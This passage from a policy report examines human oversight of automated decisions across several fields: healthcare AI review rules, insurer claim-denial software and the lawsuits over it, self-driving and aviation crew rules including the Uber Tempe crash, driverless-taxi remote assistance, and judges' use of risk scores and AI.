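- verifying no more than that the software worked or that someone filled in the form;
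- treating a clinician's silence as approval;
- overloading clinicians, or leaving them without the time or information to judge each output.

In this report's terms, the draft accepts only a human in the loop as a reviewer. Its fourth exclusion rules out a human on the loop, which the AI Act permits. Its fifth covers workload, which the AI Act addresses only with the undefined word "support".

Nolla's first stage would probably meet this definition if the physicians had enough time. Its later stages would not, since they rely first on checks after the fact and then on checks of samples. The draft would allow those stages only under an agreement like the one Nolla already has. Such agreements last up to 12 months, and the office may grant two extensions of the same length. After that, a physician would again have to approve each acne prescription unless the legislature creates a permanent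 route.

The draft would require new paperwork from hospitals, and some of it looks useful. For every AI tool, a hospital would have to record the tool's version, its class and the patients it serves. It would also have to record who may act on the output, when a clinician must review or overrule it, who is told about a failure and who is legally responsible. Before deploying a tool, the hospital would have to obtain information on how it works, even though from 28 December 2026 federal rules will no longer require certified record systems to disclose this.

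### Insurers' refusals to pay

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is "medically necessary" before they will pay for it. A refusal can keep a patient from getting care, so several states have passed laws about who may refuse. These laws mostly let insurers approve claims automatically, which is sensible because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money but rarely harms the patient. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, include human oversight of adverse determinations (refusals) among the requirements that states have continued to enact this year.

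"Human oversight" can mean very different amounts of work, as three of the best-known state laws show:

| Law | In force | What the doctor must do | Limit on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's medical history and individual circumstances | May not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity |
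| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | No new steps beyond existing review law | May not make a refusal "wholly or partly" |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | Review each refusal individually and exercise independent medical judgment | The doctor may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source |

California gives the clearest instructions because it names what the reviewer has to consider. An auditor could check whether the reviewer opened the treating clinician's letter and the patient's history. California lets either a physician or another competent health professional make the decision.

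In Arizona, an insurer's medical director must do the review personally, but the word "solely" in the law leaves room for a cursory one. A director who read the software's recommendation and then glanced at one page of the file could argue that the recommendation was not their only source. Nebraska's LB 77, in force since January 2026, has a similar weakness because it bars an algorithm only from being the sole basis for a refusal.

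Of the three laws, Texas's has the strictest wording on software but adds the least about the doctor's role. It is debatable whether software "partly" makes a refusal when it recommends one to a doctor who then agrees. Texas insurers may still use AI for administrative support and fraud detection, and the state's insurance commissioner may inspect their systems at any time. None of the three laws sets a minimum time for a review or a minimum share of wrong refusals that doctors must catch.

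The case against Cigna centers on how little time its doctors spent reviewing claims. In 2023, ProPublica described how Cigna's PxDx system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures the insurer accepted for that diagnosis. When the two did not match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor, who could sign off on refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

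Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures and ran after patients had received the care. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case go ahead, reasoning that the health plan's terms assigned decisions on medical necessity to a medical director.

Families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023 over nH Predict, software that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. They allege that the insurer used these estimates to cut off payment over the objections of patients' own doctors, and that managers expected staff to keep each patient's stay within 1% of the prediction. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide.

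If the allegation about the 1% target is true, the problem was a lack of authority rather than a lack of time. A case manager who spent an hour on the file and concluded that the patient needed another month would still have had no practical power to say so.

The families also claim that nH Predict has an error rate of more than 90%, based on the share of appealed refusals that insurers or judges reversed. That figure probably overstates the true rate, because by the families' own account only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those with strong cases are presumably more likely to do so. But with so few appeals, almost nobody checks the remaining refusals.

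In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the families' claims. The claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The case then moved on to the exchange of evidence. Neither this ruling nor the one against Cigna decided whether the allegations are true.

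Contracts matter here because the state laws have large gaps. These laws generally do not cover health plans that employers fund themselves or Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans at issue in the UnitedHealth case. Federal rules do cover Medicare Advantage. In 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end payment based on that prediction alone. This rule again prohibits sole reliance on software, and it is hard to enforce without a record of what the reviewer read.

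### Who pays when the reviewer is wrong

Clinicians who review AI outputs also have to think about malpractice claims. Bernstein and colleagues ran two experiments on how ordinary people would judge a radiologist who worked with AI, and Nonalgorithmic reports the results of both.

In the first, 652 adults read about a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist still missed it, 72.9% did. Support for the patient fell to 48.8% among people who also read that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

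These results give radiologists a reason to accept the software's flags, even those they doubt. A radiologist who wrongly rejects a flag looks worse than one who never had the software. Rejecting a false alarm spares the patient needless treatment but gives the radiologist no legal protection. A radiologist who accepted every flag from the software described in the first section would have reported 60 bleeds that did not exist.

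Publishing the false-alarm rate could weaken this incentive, because it gives the radiologist a good reason for having disagreed. But a hospital would need to measure its own rate, which may be less helpful than the experiment's. About 19% of that software's flags were false, compared with 50% in the experiment, so jurors might well be less forgiving.

In the second experiment, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand without the AI. It is therefore safer for the radiologist to read the scan and record the finding before looking at the flag. However, this gives up some of the time that trials in breast screening have shown AI can save.

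The participants were mock jurors responding to a described case. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts. The differences between the percentages are more informative because participants were randomly assigned, so the AI's role probably caused the differences, and because lawyers negotiating settlements have to guess how a jury would react.

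Utah's draft law would give clinicians another incentive to agree with the AI. Neither using nor ignoring AI would by itself be negligent, but the law would presume that a clinician who acted on a wrong AI output met the standard of care, provided that nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient could defeat this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error. Nonalgorithmic describes no matching presumption for a clinician who overrides an output that turns out to be right.

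The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer. Where a system acts before any clinician reviews its output, the draft would also treat whoever controls the system as a healthcare provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. That includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system, which could mean the hospital. A patient could recover full damages from any one of them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in *Policy Work* that it wants to put responsibility "where the real decision was made". For an acne prescription that no physician saw, the company could then not leave all the blame with the physician whose name is on it.

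## Human control of automated vehicles and aircraft

A car at 45 mph covers 66 feet every second, so a person can't approve each turn of the wheel before the car makes it. Transport rules therefore rarely require human approval of each action. Some require a person to watch and step in. Others require only a driver who can respond to a takeover request, or leave the driving to the system and hold a company responsible. Most of these rules come from vehicle and aviation law, because the AI Act leaves cars and aircraft almost entirely to their own safety legislation.

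### Who watches and who takes over

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels:

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who takes over when it cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, possibly without warning |
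| 3 | Drives by itself in set conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives by itself in set conditions | System | System, by coming to a safe stop |
| 5 | Drives by itself anywhere | System | System |

The driver's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver is on the loop and must notice the system's mistakes unaided. A Level 3 driver can stop watching the road but must respond to a takeover request. Driverless taxis are Level 4, so they can run with nobody inside, but only in certain areas and conditions.

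United Nations vehicle rules, which the EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries apply, specify how an automated car must monitor its driver and when it must act on its own. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, and since 2023 has allowed it at up to 130 km/h. The car must keep checking that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. It needs at least two signs of availability from the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a head movement or a touch on the controls. If it cannot find them, it must warn the driver, and after 15 seconds at most it must issue a takeover request. It must then normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

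Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take back control, but not all. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that drivers in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. Besides taking hold of the wheel, a driver who has been reading email needs time to find out what is going on, like Bainbridge's plant operators.

Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. The driver remains responsible throughout, and the car must monitor whether the driver is engaged. It warns drivers who look away for too long, makes the warnings more insistent if they do not respond, and finally stops. This works well when a driver is asleep or looking at a phone, but less well when a driver is watching the road while thinking about something else.

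### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but the software was unfinished, so an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. Uber had told her to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake.

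The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras. The timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
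| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The label is "bicycle" again, now in the car's path, and the software registers an emergency |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer |

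The sensors had detected Herzberg early enough. But each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not tell that she was crossing the road. Uber also had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, although the company's operators routinely encountered them.

When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay was also meant to give the operator time to take control, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash completely, and by then hard braking could not. An alarm alerted the operator when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

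Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo, but track tests by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that a standard car would have avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed significantly.

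Uber had also removed a human safeguard. Until about five months before the crash, a second employee sat beside the driver to log events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

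Uber had reason to expect this kind of lapse. In the 11 months to February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, although it rarely reviewed the footage from the cameras facing them. Vasquez had driven the same loop 73 times in self-driving mode. The investigators pointed out that people get worse at monitoring a system as its failures become rarer, so improving the software would have made her job harder.

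After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay.

### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that a crash was inevitable once Uber put her in the car without a second employee.

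*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash and was written before it was clear whether Vasquez would face charges. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a *moral* crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, which protects the reputations of the system and its builders.

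Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, when the reactor was actually losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tanks, and none for a valve that maintenance staff had left closed. Managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error.

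The Tempe crash fits Elish's concept less neatly. The plant's operators acted on misleading instruments, whereas Vasquez could have seen Herzberg through the windscreen in time to brake. She also broke a rule that she knew. She had some control, but the concept does not require a complete lack of it, and it still applies to how blame was divided. Uber's engineers and managers decided that the car would not brake by itself in an emergency and that one person would supervise it alone, but none of them was charged.

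The concept also offers a practical test for anyone setting up a review role, which is whether a reviewer who will be accountable for errors has the time, information and authority to prevent them. Uber relied on Vasquez to respond during the one second when its software would not brake, but did not tell her when that second had started.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

US rules still require at least two pilots on airline flights, and EU rules still require two on any commercial jet flight at night or under instrument flight rules. One pilot flies while the other monitors the instruments, handles the radio and challenges mistakes. Either can land the aircraft if the other falls ill.

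Aircraft makers and airlines have wanted to relax the requirement for two pilots. *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), commissioned by the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), assessed two options. In "extended minimum crew operations" (eMCOs), one pilot would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. In "single-pilot operations" (SiPOs), one pilot would fly the whole flight alone.

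EASA concluded in June 2025 that when one pilot flies alone in a current cockpit, safety equal to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). The unresolved risks were incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and having no second pilot to cross-check the first (AFM, *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, 2025). Cruise is the quietest part of a flight, which makes drowsiness more likely. EASA had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025).

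The finding is based on today's cockpit, so it does not rule out that one pilot could be safe enough with a different design. A cockpit that could detect an unconscious pilot and land by itself would need a new assessment. EASA did put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a person, whereas Uber removed its second operator without any comparable test.

Having two pilots does not guarantee safety either. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested. They stalled the aircraft, and although the captain returned, it hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Elish counts these pilots as another example of a moral crumple zone. The accident also shows the risk of relying on a resting pilot to return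 in time.

### Remote help for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi can contact a person in an office for help. In *remote assistance*, that person gives the car information or advice while the software continues to drive. For example, the car might send a picture of a blocked lane, and the person would tell it whether it can go around. *Remote driving*, in which the person steers and brakes over a network, is much more sensitive to delay.

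Waymo, the largest US operator, says it uses only the first. Some of its US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but the company told Congress that this had happened only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

The Tesla figure comes from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, in which Senator Edward J. Markey's office collects seven companies' answers to questions he sent in February 2026. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo does publish its staffing levels in *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The company provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for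 each agent on duty. Agents cannot watch every ride, so they depend on the car to detect when it needs help.

Companies also reported how long a signal takes to travel one way between car and agent:

| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US agents | 150 | Not reported |
| Waymo, overseas agents | 250 | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
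| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back to it | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Refused or not given | Refused or not given |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. For a car that has already stopped and requested assistance, a quarter of a second probably matters little compared with the quality of the answer.

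On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with no passengers stopped for a school bus that was loading children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

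The car had correctly stopped for the bus, then passed it on the remote agent's advice. Companies had assured Senator Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it. In his report, Markey asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence was to blame. Neither seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan, and only Waymo's overseas agents, about half of its remote workforce, can work with just a local licence. Other drivers were also passing the bus, so the agent may have taken their behaviour as a cue. The investigation is still open.

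Remote assistants cannot help with a decision that the car makes before contacting them. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then owned mainly by General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and followed its programmed response, pulling out of traffic with the woman underneath and dragging her about 20 feet.

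Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in the road could cause another crash, but a car that has hit a pedestrian should stay where it is until someone has looked underneath. A Level 4 car's "safe stop" therefore depends on its software correctly identifying what has just happened, and its sensors and assumptions are least reliable in a crash.

California's regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. One reason it gave was that the company had not disclosed the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December. Regulators rely on companies for recordings of such crashes, so a company that conceals what happened weakens outside oversight as well as its own.

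In a more recent crash, by contrast, a Waymo that struck a child in Santa Monica stopped in its lane almost immediately. The NTSB found that a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb. The child reported minor injuries. Once a car has stopped, a person usually has time to approve its next move, so it would be practical to require human approval after any suspected collision with a person.

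### Who answers for a driverless car

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The new rules do not cover driver-assistance systems, which remain under regulations such as Regulation 171. New UN vehicle regulations usually take at least six months to enter into force, so these are unlikely to apply before 2027.

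Manufacturers will need a safety management system and a "safety case". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes the safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The draft set no single performance threshold. This makes sense for vehicles that operate in very different places, but it relies heavily on the regulator's ability to find flaws in the manufacturer's argument. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

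Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how each authorised self-driving vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself but must respond to a takeover request. The Act's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. The immunity would not have protected someone in Vasquez's position, because it covers only authorised vehicles, not prototypes under test.

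The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for automated driving. Companies have had to report crashes to the federal road safety regulator since 2021, but Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey has asked the regulator to investigate and is working on legislation.

From July 2026, a California law lets police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Previously, police had no one to ticket because the car had no driver. The law also requires the cars to have a way for emergency crews to speak to the company, and it lets officials order a fleet out of an area.

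### The record without a driver

The main argument for removing the driver is that people are bad at supervising a good automated system. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB reviewed the research and concluded that humans are "very poor at this task". A Level 4 car does not depend on anyone's vigilance, and the crash figures for such cars are now encouraging.

Kusano and colleagues compared 7.1 million miles of driving by Waymo's driverless cars with human benchmarks. The driverless cars had crashes with any reported injury 80% less often, and police-reported crashes 55% less often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises this work and a 2025 extension to 56.7 million miles, in which the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

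Waymo had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers over 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving the newest cars, with modern driver assistance. That comparison is more useful for policy because better-equipped human drivers are the realistic alternative to driverless taxis.

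Waymo employees worked on both the crash and insurance studies, although the claims data partly protect against selective reporting. The results also cover only one company in the cities it chose, so they provide little evidence about Tesla or Zoox, or about Waymo's cars in heavy snow.

Deaths are too rare for firm conclusions. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so average driving would lead to two or three deaths over the 200 million miles Waymo had driven by February 2026. A fleet with the same death rate would still have about one chance in 11 of causing none. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week, so it is collecting the missing evidence fairly quickly.

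The figures also come from cars that can call remote staff for help. They support removing the driver, but they cannot show how safe the cars would be without that help, especially while companies keep the number of interventions secret.

Crash rates also do not measure whether a car obeys a particular rule. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses before Waymo's recall in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles, and the January incident in Austin came a month later. That incident caused no crash, so it would not change the injury and insurance figures, and a city that wants driverless cars to stop for every school bus has to count illegal passes separately.

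## Human judgment in courts and legal practice

Regulators can allow a car without a driver because what matters most is whether everyone arrives safely. Handing over a court decision is harder, since people expect a judge to hear them and give reasons. Courts and lawyers nevertheless use AI in three ways, each with its own check:

| Use of AI | Who must check | What they must check |
|---|---|---|
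| A risk score informs a decision on bail or sentence | The judge | Whether the score suits this defendant, and whether other facts support the decision |
| A judge researches or drafts with AI | The judge | The facts, law and reasoning in anything issued in the judge's name |
| A lawyer prepares a case with AI | The lawyer who signs the filing | That every cited case exists and supports the argument |

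These checks differ greatly in difficulty. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, but a lawyer can usually find out in a minute whether a case exists.

### How a risk score reaches the judge

Most US risk scores are weighted checklists. Developers study old court and police records to find which facts were associated with reoffending, then assign points to each fact. The score is the total. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac counted 28 states that used such tools at sentencing.

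The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of jurisdictions use before trial, has nine inputs: the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history. It does not use race or gender. The PSA rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A local set of rules then turns the scores into a recommendation, such as release without payment or cash bail. The judge gets a printout with the scores, the inputs and the recommendation, and is free to ignore it.

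A score of this kind estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would change that, which the judge needs to know. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that two defendants with the same score may need different decisions, because bail might prevent a crime by one and make no difference to the other.

### What Loomis allowed

The best-known US ruling on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from a commercial tool, COMPAS, which rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that the company kept its formula secret, that the scores described a group and not him, and that they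 took his gender into account.

The court upheld the sentence but set conditions. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge may use it to help assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be the determining factor. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report containing a COMPAS score must warn that the formula is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals, that some studies have questioned its treatment of minorities, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. The warning must also state that such tools need constant monitoring because populations change.

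These conditions are hard to enforce. A judge can nearly always find other factors that support a sentence, and may not know how much the words "high risk" affected the choice. Independent reasons show only that the judge could have reached the same sentence without the score. The EU Court's later test in SCHUFA comes closer to addressing the score's actual influence, because it considers how strongly the decision-maker relies on it. Applying that test requires data on many decisions, not just one judge's explanation.

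### What judges did with the scores

The best data come from the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court, held in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the trial. Clerks calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for every arrestee but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even, so the researchers could compare the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendation whether or not the judge had seen it.

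Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's early data. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 24.5% when the judge had. A court that counted only agreement would have found that the judge "followed" the recommendation about 75% of the time, although the judge's decisions would have matched it about 70% of the time without seeing it.

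Seeing the score did not measurably change the judge's error rate. A decision counted as an error if the judge set cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or released someone who then missed court or committed a crime. Always following the score would have been worse, mainly because it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white arrestees. The score had little effect on racial differences in the judge's own decisions.

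Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The score again moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% were released without payment when the score was available and 58% when it was not. But the share of all defendants who committed a new crime was nearly the same, at 28% with scores and 27% without. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change either.

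The researchers' best guess is that the score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and that bail rarely changed behaviour. They estimated that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to pay a small cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect prediction would have been of little use to the court.

In a second trial, in Utah, judges were harsher than the recommendations, whereas the Dane County judge was usually more lenient. The Utah judges made the first bail decision from a paper file, with no hearing. In the 9,855 cases that Imai and colleagues analysed, judges set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases decided without the score and 46.1% of all cases decided with it. The PSA's formula is the same in both places, so a high rate of departures isn't enough to establish whether the score, the local rules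 or the judge is at fault.

In 2002 Virginia introduced a sentencing score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences, to identify those whom judges could safely divert from jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet, and a ticked box on its cover means the defendant is "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge sees a rank and a recommendation, but no estimate of the probability of reoffending.

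Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible offenders' sentences before and after the change, using offenders who were not eligible for a score as a comparison group. They also compared defendants just above and below the cutoff. Those who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who barely missed it, so the box did affect decisions. But judges followed a recommendation to divert only 44% of the time. Overall incarceration of eligible offenders did not change, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also found no detectable gain in public safety.

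The score did not measurably change the racial gap in sentences across the state, although the estimates could not rule out a moderate increase. In the courts that responded most to the score, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

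An experiment can test more directly how people combine a score with their own judgment. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had online participants read profiles of defendants and predict how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again. Some participants also saw a risk score. Because participants gave probabilities, the study could measure how far the score moved their predictions, rather than just how often they departed from it. Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. The score also raised their predictions more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

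A companion paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting the score. Participants did not rely on the score more when it was more accurate, however it was presented. These participants were not judges and nobody's liberty was at stake, so the size of the effects may not carry over to a courtroom. The racial pattern is worrying mainly because the Virginia courts that used their score most showed a similar one.

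### Do departures correct the score?

A judge who corrects a score should override it mostly when it is wrong. The Dane County judge avoided some unnecessary bail that following the score would have imposed, so the freedom to override it was useful. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the recommendation did not clearly improve how often the judge overrode it correctly.

In a sharper test, the Virginia study's researchers built their own model of reoffending from court records and checked whether judges departed from the official score when their model's prediction differed from it. They found no sign of this. Judges may have known things that neither model captured, but if so, that knowledge did not clearly reduce reoffending.

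Age did predict departures. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. Virginia's score added 13 points for anyone under 30, more than the nine it added for five or more previous incarcerations. Young people do reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. With judges free to depart from the score, young defendants' likelihood of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with the 15 percentage points it would have risen if judges had followed the score completely.

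I would call that a correction of the score's purpose, because the score estimates risk, while a sentence also has to take account of blame and the harm that prison does. For predicting who will reoffend, the evidence suggests that departures from the score mostly add inconsistency. In a survey, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score, and one remarked, "I also don't go to psychics". A defendant's sentence could therefore depend on whether the judge trusted the tool. Among defendants the score did not recommend for diversion, judges were also about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores, a gap that is hard to defend as mercy or as better prediction.

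However, Virginia's data are more than 20 years old, and the Dane County data cannot show how much judges differ from one another, because the early analysis that *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses covers only one judge. Removing the judge would not clearly be fairer, either. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) estimates that judges wrongly detained 39.7% of white and 51.4% of Black defendants, but also that the risk tool's ability to identify people who would fail differed by race.

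Written reasons would help separate the good departures from the bad. Virginia's judges had to justify a sentence outside the state's guidelines, but both diversion and the ordinary sentence counted as inside them, so a judge could ignore the ticked box without explanation. If judges had to write a reason, such as "aged 19, first offence", an appeal court or sentencing commission could check it. Judges are unlikely to write down a racial bias, so the commission would also have to compare how often they depart for defendants of different races who have the same score.

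### Judges who use AI themselves

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, are outside this category. Recital 61 adds that AI may support judges, but the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". From December 2027, the binding requirement will be the Act's general duty of human oversight.

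Existing guidance for judges is more practical:

- In England and Wales, guidance revised in October 2025 makes judges personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name. It accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text, but does not recommend it for legal research that the judge cannot verify or for legal analysis.
- The Council of Europe's ethical charter on AI in courts dates from 2018. Its principles include non-discrimination, transparency and user control, which means that a judge must be able to go back to the decisions and data behind a result and must not be bound by it.
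- California required courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy by December 2025. Staff, and judges doing administrative work, must take reasonable steps to verify the output. For judges deciding cases, similar guidelines are advisory.

California's split probably reflects respect for judicial independence, but it leaves the firmest rule covering the less important work.

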